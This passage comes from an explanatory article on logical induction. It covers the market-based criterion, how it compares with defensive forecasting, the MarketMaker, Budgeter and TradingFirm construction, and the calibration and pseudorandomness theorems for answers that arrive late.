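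A more patient trader buys the first theorem on day 1, waits until its proof arrives on day 10, buys the 10th theorem on that day, waits until day 100, and so on. This trader never has more than 50 cents at risk and gains 50 cents each time a proof arrives. By day one million its gains total only 3 dollars, but they grow without limit, so the trader exploits the market. How fast the gains grow doesn't matter. The size of the lower bound doesn't matter either, because a trader who risks 1,000 dollars can divide every order by 1,000 and risk 1 dollar.

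### The choice of polynomial time

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience. A polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial, so a trader can recalculate all its earlier orders each day, or run another trader's program as part of its own, and still count as efficient. Their method needs only some way of listing the traders and the proved sentences. If traders had to finish within a fixed multiple of n² steps, the resulting markets would detect fewer patterns and take less time to compute. The sentences could also describe something non-mathematical, such as the pixels of a webcam image, in which case the market's prices would come to reflect patterns in the image.

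The criterion must also limit what traders can compute. Consider again the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", with a new version for each day. Continuity protects the reasoner from traders who have to react to the price. But a trader who can calculate the price in advance can order or sell one share, a fixed amount that does not depend on the price. Such an order is continuous, and it gains at least 50 cents once the process has settled the sentence.

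If the language can describe the market's own program, any computable market has some computable trader that exploits it. By the same argument, no polynomial-time program can compute the prices of a logical inductor over such a language. The criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the reasoner's, and the reasoner needs more time than any of the traders.

### What changes from defensive forecasting

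Logical induction keeps the basic set-up of the game of Vovk and colleagues, with these differences:

| | Defensive forecasting | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Claims priced each day | One | Every sentence of the language |
| Later prices for the same claim | None | A new price every day, so traders can resell |
| Arrival of answers | Straight after the forecast | When the process proves them, possibly never |
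| Links between answers | None, since the opponent may choose any answer | Connectives from the start, other links as the process proves them |
| Bettors | One continuous strategy | Every efficiently computable trader |
| Value of a bet | Cash at the end of the round | Its value in all plausible worlds |
| Guarantee | The bettor's capital never grows | No trader with bounded losses gains without limit |

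The idea of pricing many claims at once predates logical induction. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, from 2005, proves the same theorem for a forecaster who predicts a list of quantities in each round. The bettor announces a continuous function that gives a stake for each quantity. For each quantity, the bettor gains the stake times the difference between outcome and forecast, and these gains are added together. The forecaster chooses among the weighted averages of the possible outcomes and the limits of those averages. If the quantities are the ten claims about which digit stands in a given place of pi, exactly one of them is true, so the ten forecasts always add up to 1. A forecaster can therefore respect logical links in this game if it knows them before it makes the forecast. In logical induction, the links may be theorems that nobody has proved yet.

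The guarantee in the last row is weaker. There are infinitely many efficient traders, and a reasoner with finite time each day can only account for them gradually. A trader may make money before the reasoner accounts for it, and some traders will end up with a profit. For example, a trader that buys one share of a true sentence at 50 cents and then stops permanently gains 50 cents. The criterion only requires the profit to be bounded.

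### A weaker form of the Dutch book condition

Garrabrant and colleagues follow Hacking and Eells in weakening the ban on Dutch books and require only that no efficiently computable strategy can keep extracting money.

The criterion changes both who may bet and how much a market must lose to fail. A market may price "the digit is even" at 60 cents and "the digit is odd" at 50 cents, lose 10 cents to a bookie, and still be a logical inductor, as long as its total losses from such mistakes stay bounded. "Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Each trader's order on a given day involves a limited number of shares, whatever the prices, so finitely many bad days can change the trader's gains by only a finite amount. A reasoner could therefore price every sentence at 1 for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion.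 The main drawback of the approach is that no finite record of prices can show whether a market satisfies the criterion.

The criterion also differs from Hacking's proposal in when it values the bets. The worlds that the process has not yet ruled out correspond closely to what Hacking called personally possible. But Hacking asks whether a set of bets is sure to lose given what the person knows now, whereas the criterion values the bets on all later days too, as proofs arrive and rule out more worlds. Hacking's terms allow a market to be 99% sure of a 7 for one distant digit of pi after another, because on each day the reasoner has not ruled out any value for the digit. Such a market would still lose steadily to a trader who sold those shares and waited for the answers, provided that sevens turn up about a tenth of the time.

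The criterion is stricter than the ban on sure losses in one respect. Suppose a market prices an undecidable sentence at 0 forever. A trader can take one free share a day without risking anything, and in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, the holdings grow by a dollar a day. This counts as exploitation, even though no proof will ever turn the gain into cash and the reasoner loses nothing in the worlds where the sentence is false. A trader can also exploit a price that falls towards 0 without reaching it, by buying one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The number of shares grows without limit, while their total cost is at most 1 dollar.

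This rule seems right as a rule about belief, because a reasoner who has no proof against a claim should not become certain that it is false. It would be hard to justify if its only aim were to protect the reasoner's money, since the loss may never happen.

### Precursors

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as combining two ideas from 1964. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that uses every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Haim Gaifman studied how to assign probabilities consistently to the sentences of a logic. In the combined approach, the reasoner receives only a stream of statements from the theorem prover, such as "#8517 is false", where the numbers stand for sentences. It learns patterns from them much as Solomonoff's predictor learns from 0s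 and 1s. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their approach as close in spirit to Hacking's, and credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the argument that computational complexity matters to logical uncertainty.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock for the idea of using a market. In 2012, those three studied a prediction market as a learning algorithm. Its bettors follow the Kelly rule, staking a fraction of their capital that depends on how far they disagree with the price. Garrabrant and colleagues present their result as extending this idea from ordinary events to every sentence of a formal language.

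"Logical Induction" does not mention defensive forecasting, and its reference list contains nothing by Vovk, Shafer, Takemura, Dawid, Kakade or Foster. This is a real omission, because the overlap is large. In explaining why its method works, the paper stresses that traders need not predict anything themselves, but only look at the combined prices and profit from flaws in them. It also stresses that continuous trading guarantees stable prices even for sentences about those prices. The bettor in the 2005 game of Vovk and colleagues already works this way, and their answer to Dawid's counterexample is the same as the paper's later answer to the paradoxical sentence.

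The idea goes back further, to Levin's work in 1976. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Levin considered tests that score each pair of an outcome and a probability distribution. The average score under the distribution must be at most 1, so a very high score is a reason to reject that distribution. He proved that for any such test satisfying a weak form of continuity, there is a distribution that scores at most 1 whatever the outcome. Levin's forecasts are not computable in general, while those from the versions based on betting games are.

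Credit for the idea of defeating a continuous bettor by choosing the right price belongs to this earlier work, though Garrabrant and colleagues may well have arrived at it independently. They contributed the treatment of claims that stay open, which uses the deductive process and valuation by plausible worlds, and the proof that a computable market can satisfy the resulting criterion.

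## How a market that satisfies the criterion is computed

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving a three-part algorithm that computes one for any deductive process. MarketMaker takes one trader's order formula in advance and sets the day's prices so that the trader gains almost nothing. Budgeter cuts a trader's orders so that its losses stay within a fixed sum. TradingFirm combines the budgeted orders of all the efficient traders into a single large trader, and MarketMaker sets prices against that trader.

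### Setting prices against one known trader

On day n, MarketMaker receives the trader's formula and all earlier prices, and must choose that day's prices. The formula involves only finitely many sentences, and MarketMaker prices every other sentence at 0. If the formula involves two sentences, a choice of prices for them is a point in a square with sides from 0 to 1. With k sentences, it is a point in a k-dimensional cube.

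With one sentence, the three cases of defensive forecasting settle the price. For several sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts any list of prices. For each sentence, the rule adds the number of shares that the trader would buy at those prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new P(A) = max(0, min(1, P(A) + shares of A ordered))

Adding shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the rule only serves to pick out the prices that it leaves unchanged. It is continuous because the order is continuous, and it never leads outside the cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such rule leaves at least one point of the cube where it is. At that point, one of these holds for each sentence:

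- The trader orders no shares.
- The trader buys shares and the price is 1. The order would push the price higher, but the cut-off holds it at 1.
- The trader sells shares and the price is 0.

Nobody can profit by buying at a dollar or by selling for nothing, so the trader gains nothing in any world.

The fixed point may be irrational. For example, a trader that orders 1 − 2P(A)² shares of A stops trading only at a price of 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A market's prices have to be rational, so MarketMaker goes through all lists of rational prices one by one. It stops at the first list for which the trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars today under every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the order. The search always ends because the gain is at most zero at the fixed point and varies continuously with the prices. It therefore stays below 2⁻ⁿ at all rational prices close enough to the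 fixed point.

Against the trader above, a price of 70 cents works through day 7. At that price the trader buys 0.02 shares and gains at most 0.6 cents, which is below the day 7 limit of about 0.78 cents. On day 8 the limit halves to about 0.39 cents, so MarketMaker must set a price that reduces the trader's possible gain, such as 70.7 cents.

The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than 1 dollar over any number of days, so the trader's total gain stays below 1 dollar in every world and the trader can't exploit the market. This works against any trader whose orders a computer can calculate, however slowly.

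### An example with two sentences

Suppose two traders trade only the sentences A and "not A". The opinion trader buys 0.8 − P(A) shares of A, so it acts as if A had a probability of 80%. The arbitrage trader has no opinion about A and buys 1 − P(A) − P(not A) shares of each sentence. One share of each pays exactly a dollar in every plausible world, so this trader buys when the pair costs less than a dollar and sells when it costs more.

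If only the opinion trader existed, MarketMaker could price A at 0.8 and would price "not A" at 0, since nobody trades it. An arbitrage trader could then buy 0.2 shares of each for 16 cents and be sure of 20 cents. With both traders in the market, the combined orders are:

- for A: (0.8 − P(A)) + (1 − P(A) − P(not A)) = 1.8 − 2P(A) − P(not A)
- for "not A": 1 − P(A) − P(not A)

The order for "not A" is zero only if the two prices add up to 1. The order for A is then 0.8 − P(A), which is zero when P(A) is 0.8. So both traders stop trading only when A costs 0.8 and "not A" costs 0.2. The edges of the square contain no other fixed point, because the traders never buy "not A" at a price of 1 or sell it at a price of 0, and the same is true of A once the prices add up to 1.

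Adjusting one price at a time can approach the prices at which all trade stops without ever reaching them. For example, if "not A" starts at a price of 0, trade in A stops at 0.9. Trade in "not A" then stops at 0.1, but at that price the traders start selling A again. Repeating the adjustments gives prices of 0.85 and 0.15, then 0.825 and 0.175, and so on.

Repeatedly applying the adjustment rule can fail to reach a fixed point. At prices of 0 and 0, the traders order 1.8 shares of A and 1 share of "not A", so the rule moves both prices to 1. At 1 and 1, they sell 1.2 shares of A and 1 share of "not A", so the rule moves both prices back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, so MarketMaker searches for prices.

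| P(A) | P(not A) | Order for A | Order for "not A" | Largest possible gain | Days on which MarketMaker accepts the prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | $2.80 | None |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $0.24 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | $0.15 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | $0.0125 | 1 to 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | $0 | All |

MarketMaker takes the largest possible gain over all four ways of assigning true and false to A and "not A", including the impossible one in which both are true. At prices of 0.8 and 0, the traders together gain 4 cents in every plausible world, but they would gain 24 cents if both sentences were true, and MarketMaker uses the 24 cents. It applies no logic, not even the rule for "not". The prices add to 1 only because the arbitrage trader is in the market.

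### Keeping a trader within a budget

The criterion covers infinitely many traders, but MarketMaker handles only one. Adding all their orders together would not work, because one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. If one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined orders gain nothing, even though the first trader exploits the market. Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses.

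Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. Before passing on the day's order, it works out two amounts for each plausible world W. One is the money left, M(W), which is b plus the value in W of everything the trader already holds. The other is today's loss, L(W), which is how much the new order would lose in W at today's prices. It then multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

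1 / max(1, L(W)/M(W))

If the trader can afford the order in every plausible world, this factor is 1 and the order is unchanged. Otherwise, the factor shrinks the order until the trader can just afford it in the worst plausible world. Today's prices are not yet known, so the factor is a formula in those prices. It uses only the operations that trading formulas allow, including the safe division 1/max(1, x), so the budgeted order is still continuous in the prices.

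Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar already holds 2 shares of A, bought for 80 cents in total. It has 20 cents left in worlds where A is false and $2.20 in worlds where A is true. It now orders a share of B at 50 cents. In a world where A and B are both false, it would lose 50 cents and has only 20, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 0.4 and the trader buys 0.4 shares. If the deductive process has already proved "A or B", no plausible world makes both false, and the trader can buy the full share. The algorithm uses logic and the proved sentences only in this budget check.

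Once a trader's original orders would have lost b dollars or more in some plausible world, Budgeter blocks all its later orders. In the example without the proof of "A or B", the trader buys its 0.4 shares and can never trade again, even if the process proves A the next day. The impatient trader of the previous section, who bought one true theorem a day at 50 cents and waited longer and longer for the proofs, would use up a budget of 10 dollars on day 24.

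A budget of b dollars does not affect a trader whose losses stay below b dollars. An exploiting trader's losses are bounded by definition, so some whole-number budget is large enough to leave its trades unchanged. We can't know that budget in advance, so TradingFirm uses every whole-number budget.

### Combining all the traders

TradingFirm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No general method can tell whether a given program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard technique of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, they run the program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if it has not produced a valid order by then, it orders nothing. The list therefore contains every efficient trader and nothing else. No such list exists for all computable traders, because there would be no time limit after which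 to stop running a program. MarketMaker can defeat any single computable trader, but no computable market over a rich enough language can defeat them all.

Trader k in the list starts on day k. TradingFirm runs it at every whole-dollar budget b from 1 dollar up, and multiplies its orders at each budget by the weight 2^(−k−b). For example, trader 1 with a budget of 1 dollar has weight 1/4, and trader 2 with a budget of 3 dollars has weight 1/32. The firm's order is the sum of these weighted orders.

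This sum has infinitely many terms, but TradingFirm can compute it in finite time. Only n traders have started by day n, and the number of shares they can have ordered through that day is limited whatever the prices are, so none of them could have lost more than some amount C. Budgets above C therefore leave a trader's orders unchanged, and the firm can combine them into one term with weight 2^(−k−C).

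On day n, the full algorithm first runs TradingFirm, which uses the earlier prices to compute a formula for its trades as a function of that day's prices. MarketMaker then sets prices at which the formula gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The trades and the prices depend on each other, but the computation isn't circular because TradingFirm fixes its formula before MarketMaker chooses the prices.

### Why no efficient trader exploits the market

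The proof compares what the firm can lose through bad traders with what it would gain from an exploiting one. Trader k with budget b never loses more than b dollars, so it can cost the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b). For trader 1, these amounts are

1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + 4/32 + … = 1 dollar

over all budgets. For trader 2 they come to 50 cents, for trader 3 to 25 cents, and so on. All the traders at all budgets can therefore lose the firm at most 2 dollars between them.

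Now suppose that trader k exploits the market. Leaving out its orders before day k changes its holdings by a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market from day k on. Choose a budget b large enough that Budgeter never interferes with it, and let V be the value of its holdings in some plausible world. The firm's holdings in that world are then worth at least

V / 2^(k+b) − 2

If V had no upper limit, neither would the firm's value. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's value below 1 dollar in every world on every day, so V has an upper limit and trader k does not exploit the market. The algorithm's prices therefore meet the logical induction criterion.

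The same inequality limits each trader's profit. Since V / 2^(k+b) − 2 is less than 1, V is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). If the tenth trader on the list needs a budget of 5 dollars, it can gain up to 98,304 dollars from day 10 onwards. The hundredth trader, with a budget of 1 dollar, could gain up to about 8 × 10^30 dollars. These limits are finite, which is enough to satisfy the criterion, but they are so large that the guarantee does little to limit early mistakes.

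As in defensive forecasting, traders who have made money gain influence over the prices, here because Budgeter lets them place larger orders. Each trader is entered in many copies with different budgets, and if it keeps losing, each copy stops trading when its budget runs out.

### Every logical inductor as a market

John Wentworth has proved a converse. For any logical inductor, there is a market of traders that includes all the efficient ones and can produce exactly the same prices.

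Suppose a single trader T does not exploit the given prices. Add a trader M who always places the opposite order, selling 3 shares whenever T buys 3. The two orders cancel at the given prices, so a market maker could set those prices. M loses whatever T gains, so if T's gains are bounded, M can start with a budget above that bound and trade forever. If T exploited the prices, its gains would have no limit, and M would run out of money and have to stop.

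With infinitely many traders, M places the opposite of their combined order. Wentworth requires the total budget of all the traders to be finite, but this does not seem to be enough, because budgets limit what the traders lose and M has to cover what they gain. If trader k gains 4^k dollars and has weight 2^(−k), each trader's gain is finite, but the weighted gains are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and M would need an unlimited budget. Giving smaller weights to traders who gain more repairs the result. Such weights always exist because no trader has unlimited gains.

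The market Wentworth constructs is rather artificial. M cancels the other traders' orders at every price, so a market maker could just as well have chosen different prices. The result shows that a market could have produced any logical inductor's prices, but a reasoner doesn't have to run a market to arrive at them.

### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't give a figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational prices. Even if the firm trades only ten sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 price lists, and for each one it has to check 1,024 assignments of true and false. MarketMaker's limit also halves every day, so if the orders stay about equally sensitive to prices, the price grid has to become twice as fine each day, which multiplies the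 number of lists by about a thousand. New traders also join the firm and bring new sentences.

The algorithm also cannot concentrate on one question. Even if we care only about Goldbach's conjecture, it still has to price whatever sentences the listed traders trade. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could consult a logical inductor about which facts bear on the conjecture and use the answers to decide what to work on, but they call this speculative.

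A logical inductor that spends more time computing each day's prices can presumably get them right in fewer days, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how many fewer days it would need for a given amount of extra time.

### No computable deadline

No logical inductor can come with a general guarantee of when its prices will be accurate. Suppose a computable function f gave a deadline for every sentence and every margin 1/b, so that the price of any theorem stayed above 1 − 1/b on every day after f(sentence, 1/b). With b = 10, every theorem would cost more than 90 cents after its deadline.

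Such a function could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of the sentence. The other looks for a whole number b and a day after the deadline for 1/b on which the sentence's price is at most 1 − 1/b.

If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search through the prices never does, because the price stays above 1 − 1/b after the deadline for each b. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price cannot converge to 1, because a trader could sell another share each time the price came closer to 1, at bounded risk. The price of an undecidable sentence cannot fall to 0 for the same reason. So for some b the price is at or below 1 − 1/b infinitely often, including on some day after the deadline, and the search through the prices succeeds. One of the two searches therefore always ends, and which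 one ends shows whether the sentence is a theorem. But for any theory that can describe computer programs, no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems, so f cannot exist.

The reasoner can compute the price of a sentence for any given day, and it knows that the price of every theorem will eventually approach $1. But if the price is still 60 cents after a billion days, it has no general way to tell whether the sentence is unprovable or just has a long proof.

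### Spoiled prices

The previous section gave part of the reason a logical inductor remains a logical inductor when its prices change on finitely many days. But a trader's later orders may also depend on the changed prices, so the proof has to account for those orders.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices every sentence at 0 on day 23 and otherwise matches a logical inductor. This market still satisfies the criterion. Suppose a trader exploited it, with some later orders that depend on the day 23 prices. A copy of this trader could replace those prices with 0 in its formulas and trade in the unspoiled market. From day 24 on, the copy would place the same orders at the same prices, so its gains would differ from the original trader's by at most a fixed amount. It would then exploit a logical inductor, which is impossible.

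Changing prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. One could therefore use prices from any better source for the first million days, when the algorithm's firm contains only the first million traders on an arbitrary list, and keep the guarantee.

### The comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Garrabrant and colleagues reply to complaints about efficiency that they never meant logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run but which has been useful in theory. Its basic method is now common in statistics and machine learning, where programs that combine a limited number of experts often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will lead to similar methods for uncertainty about logical facts. They also expect it to help designers of AI systems, who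 could relate a practical shortcut to an ideal algorithm with known properties.

"Logical Induction" (2016) suggests an experiment with a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders. A standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, would be used to find prices at which the traders almost stop trading. According to the paper, nobody had yet tested whether such a program would learn logical patterns.

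The comparison seems fair as a description of the algorithm's purpose. Part of the construction also applies directly to small cases. If the firm contains only ten traders, the proof still works for those ten, and their profits have the same limits as before. But the search for prices takes a lot of computation, even with few traders, if they trade many sentences.

### Later versions

At least one programmer has written the algorithm in Python. The user supplies the list of traders, because going through all possible programs would make any test impractical. The program can price a handful of sentences.

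Abram Demski sketches a simpler market in *Market Logic I*, where the market maker matches buyers with sellers and takes no risk itself. Suppose one trader has 70 cents to spend on shares and another has 30 cents to bet against them. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents. The buyer pays 70 cents for one share, and the market maker passes the money to the seller, who now has a dollar, enough to pay the buyer if the share turns out to be worth a dollar. If the price later falls to 50 cents, the buyer has lost 20 cents and the seller has gained 20. In general, the price is the buyers' money as a fraction of all the money bet, so traders with more money have more influence on it.

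Demski offers this to remove an assumption, not as a faster algorithm, and leaves parts of it undefined. Demski argues that the 2016 algorithm gives no independent justification for classical logic or ordinary probability, since its rules for betting on Boolean combinations of sentences assume both. According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the 2016 paper built them in with explicit exchange rules. For example, if a share of S cost 50 cents and a share of "not S" cost 45, a trader could buy a fifth of each for 19 cents and exchange them with the market maker for 20.

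*Bounded Oracle Induction* replaces the search for prices with a limited reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, which may themselves consult it. The paper calculates how powerful the oracle has to be. It conjectures, but does not prove, that the resulting method keeps all the properties of logical induction.

Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* shows how to protect against stronger traders, those that run in exponential time, without a new algorithm. Such a trader may use up to c × 2^(n^c) steps on day n for some constant c. If we keep only the prices that any ordinary logical inductor gives on day 2^(2^n) for each n (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), no exponential-time trader can exploit the resulting sequence of prices.

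Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit the new sequence. An ordinary trader could then copy its orders on the days 2^(2^n) of the original market and do nothing on all other days. On day 2^(2^n), a polynomial-time trader may take 2^(2^n) steps or more, which is eventually far more than the copied trader needs, because 2^n outgrows any fixed power of n. The copy would be efficient and would exploit the original market, which is impossible. The extra protection comes entirely from waiting. For example, the fifth price list in the new sequence is from day 4,294,967,296 of the old one. The converse fails, because prices that resist exponential-time traders on the days 2^(2^n) can be anything on the days between.

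## Calibration when the answers arrive late

An efficient trader could profit from a persistent bias, so a market that no such trader exploits should be calibrated. But when answers arrive late, even the best possible forecasts can have a terrible record. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in the kth block make the same claim, that a certain distant digit of pi is even. The digit's position is Ack(k, k), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. For k = 4, the position already has far more digits than the universe has atoms. The reasoner prices one sentence a day, so it finishes each later block long before anyone could compute the digit.

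A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. Suppose, for illustration, that the first four blocks turn out false, false, true and false. (The first few digits are in fact easy to look up, so the numbers stand for what happens in later blocks.)

| After block | Sentences so far | True sentences | Frequency of truth | Bias of a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
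| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | +0.50 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 0% | +0.50 |
| 3 | 111 | 100 | 90% | −0.40 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 100 | 9% | +0.41 |

Each block has about nine times as many sentences as all the earlier blocks together, so a single digit of pi determines most of the record. The forecasts look far too low after the third block and far too high after the fourth. On day 200, when 100 of the 200 sentences are true, they look perfect. Over the four blocks, the frequency of truth is between 40% and 60% only from day 19 to day 27 and from day 167 to day 250.

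Scoring each forecast by its error does not help either, as *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* shows with fair coins in place of digits. The kth coin determines the outcome of 10^(k−1) predictions, and forecasters make all of them before they see the coin. The penalty for a prediction is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 each time. After a block of heads, a gambler who always says 100% heads has an average penalty of at most about 0.1, which is about 0.15 lower. After a block of tails, a gambler who always says 100% tails has the same lead. To keep up with both gamblers, a forecaster would have to lean towards the right side on every toss, and with fair coins everyone fails at this infinitely often. So no forecaster's average penalty stays close to that of the better gambler, although 50% is the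 best forecast anyone can make.

Giving later predictions less weight works only if the weights suit how fast the blocks grow. If the nth prediction counts in proportion to 1/n, blocks that grow tenfold all have about the same weight, but blocks of 10^(10^k) predictions do not. The 2016 paper objects that choosing the weights to suit each case amounts to building in the right answer. It proposes comparing forecasters only on predictions far enough apart that the answer to each one arrives before the next prediction.

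Another idea is to check conditional forecasts, since a reasoner who has seen one sentence of a block should be certain of the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because the goal is usually a sentence's unconditional probability. There are 2^(n−1) possible sets of answers to the first n−1 sentences, and an unconditional probability computed from that many conditional ones could contain exponentially many small errors.

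### Which checks the theorems allow

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about the calibration of logical inductors. All of them concern the price of the nth sentence on day n, and all have these conditions:

- A polynomial-time program can write out the nth sentence. It need not know whether the sentence is true.
- The deductive process eventually proves or refutes every sentence in the sequence. Otherwise there would be no truth value to compare with the price.
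- The weighting comes from a formula of the kind that traders use. A polynomial-time program writes the formula for day n, which may contain prices up to that day and varies continuously with them.
- The total weight grows without limit, so the check never runs out of predictions.

A weighting may select even-numbered days, sentences that contain a certain symbol, or days on which some other sentence cost more than 70 cents the day before. It can't select the sentences that will turn out true, unless a quick program can recognise them. The weight can depend on the price being examined, but it must change gradually as that price changes. For example, it can be 0 at prices up to 50 cents, rise linearly to 1 at 51 cents, and stay at 1 above that.

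By the theorem on recurring unbiasedness, 0 is a limit point of the bias under these conditions. This means that the bias is within 0.01 of 0 on infinitely many days, within 0.001 on infinitely many days, and so on for every smaller margin, though it need not stay close to 0. If the bias converges, it converges to 0.

Recurring calibration follows from this. A weighting can select the prices between two numbers, such as 0.75 and 0.85, and fade to 0 near the ends. If its total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of truth has a limit point between 0.75 and 0.85, so if the frequency converges, its limit is in that range. This is because the average of the selected prices always lies in that range, and the frequency of truth is close to that average whenever the bias is close to 0.

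Recurring calibration alone would be easy to cheat. Suppose a reasoner prices 100 sentences at 80 cents and only 70 of them are true. If it also prices 50 obvious theorems at 80 cents, then 120 of the 150 sentences are true, which is exactly 80%. Recurring unbiasedness covers this case, provided that a quick program can recognise the obvious theorems. A weighting that selects only the theorems has a bias of −0.2, and one that selects only the other sentences has a bias of +0.1.

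### Why the bias need not converge

The proof of recurring unbiasedness shows why the theorem guarantees only a limit point. Suppose prices were too low in the long run, with the bias below −2ε from some day on. Then, starting from any later day k, a trader could buy shares in proportion to the weights until it had bought a total of one share. It would scale its purchases down by a factor of ε/(1 + k), so that the predictions it missed before day k could make a difference of at most ε. The bias would be below −2ε when it finished buying, so the trader would gain at least ε once the answers arrived.

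There would be such a trader for every starting day. A single trader could run them in turn, starting a new one whenever enough old shares had paid out, and gain ε each time at bounded risk. So the bias cannot stay below −2ε forever, and the same argument with sales shows that it cannot stay above 2ε. It must either return close to 0 from one side or keep changing sign. If it keeps changing sign, it must also pass close to 0, because each new prediction moves the bias by less as the total weight grows.

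The trader's budget determines the day on which it finishes buying. If the bias is below −2ε every day, it is below −2ε on that day. If the bias is that low only on some days, the trader may finish on a day when it is positive, and lose money. A trader who saw the record after the third block and bought every sentence in the fourth would lose 50 cents a share. A trader cannot profit from these swings without predicting the digits, so the criterion does not rule them out.

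### Unbiasedness from feedback

The bias does converge to 0 if the weighting leaves enough time between predictions. The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback adds a condition, which Garrabrant and colleagues call good feedback. The weighting must be 0 except on an increasing list of days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, with f(n) greater than n. A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. Most importantly, a program must be able to work out whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in at most about f(n+1) steps, so that each answer can be found by the time the next prediction counts.

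Suppose that settling the nth sentence takes 2ⁿ steps. A suitable list of days is then 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, the last of which has 19,729 digits. If each answer arrived by the next day on the list, and that day were at most the cube of the one before, a trader could compute the answer on the day of the prediction, leaving no uncertainty. For claims that stay uncertain, the days on the list therefore have to spread out faster than any polynomial.

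To prove the theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader who starts with 1 dollar. On each day in the list it buys shares of that day's sentence, and the number of shares is ε times its current wealth times the weight. On the next day in the list it sells them at the market price. By then a quick program knows the answer, and a logical inductor's price must be close to the truth, because otherwise such a program could profit from the difference. The trader's wealth is therefore all in cash before it makes its next bet. This is how it avoids the problem that delay causes for the bettors of Vovk and colleagues, who stake a fraction of a capital that they may not know. Taking logarithms as before gives

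ln(wealth) ≥ ε · W · (−bias − 2ε) − C

where W is the total weight so far and C is a constant that covers the early days, when the selling prices may still have been far from the truth. If the bias is below −3ε on infinitely many days, the logarithm of the wealth is at least ε²W − C on those days, so the wealth has no upper limit. The trader only ever stakes a fraction of what it has, so it never loses more than its first dollar. It would therefore exploit the market.

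This argument works even if the bias is low only on some days, as long as there are infinitely many of them. All earlier bets have paid out by each of those days, so if the bias is large on one of them, the trader has already collected the profit. For sequences like the blocks, Garrabrant and colleagues write that this is "perhaps the best we can hope for".

### Sentences that look random

The theorems so far concern averages, but another gives sensible prices for individual sentences, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. It uses a definition of when a sequence of true and false sentences looks random to a limited reasoner. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every permitted weighting whose total weight grows without limit, the weighted share of true sentences converges to p. If the truth of each sentence were decided by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability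 p, the sequence would meet this definition with probability 1.

The 2016 paper on unbounded delays worked with real coins because it had no such definition. It left open what probability a reasoner should assign to a fact it could compute but lacks the time to work out, and what it means for a fixed sequence to be random relative to polynomial-time programs. The definition in "Logical Induction" answers both questions in terms of the permitted weightings.

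The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies states that if a polynomial-time program can write out the sentences, the deductive process eventually settles all of them, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. Suppose instead that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days. Then the following trader exploits the market:

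1. Each day, it counts how many of its shares are still unresolved. Running the deductive process takes time, so on day n it spends at most n steps on checking each sentence. It treats a share as unresolved until a check succeeds, which may be long after the proof has arrived.
2. It works out how many more shares it could buy without holding more than one unresolved share in total.
3. It buys that many shares of today's sentence if the price is p − ε or less, and none if the price is p − ε/2 or more. In between, it buys a proportional amount.

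The trader buys an unlimited number of shares over time. If it didn't, there would be a day after which it bought less than half a share in total. Every share bought before that day would eventually count as resolved. The trader would then be free to buy more than half a share, and would do so the next time the price fell below p − ε, which is a contradiction.

So the trader's purchases are themselves a permitted weighting with unlimited total weight, and since the sequence is pseudorandom, the share of its purchases that pay out converges to p. From some day on, this share is at least p − ε/4. Each purchase cost at most p − ε/2 per share. Allowing for one unresolved share that may turn out worthless, the trader's holdings in every plausible world are worth at least

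(ε/4) × (shares bought) − 1

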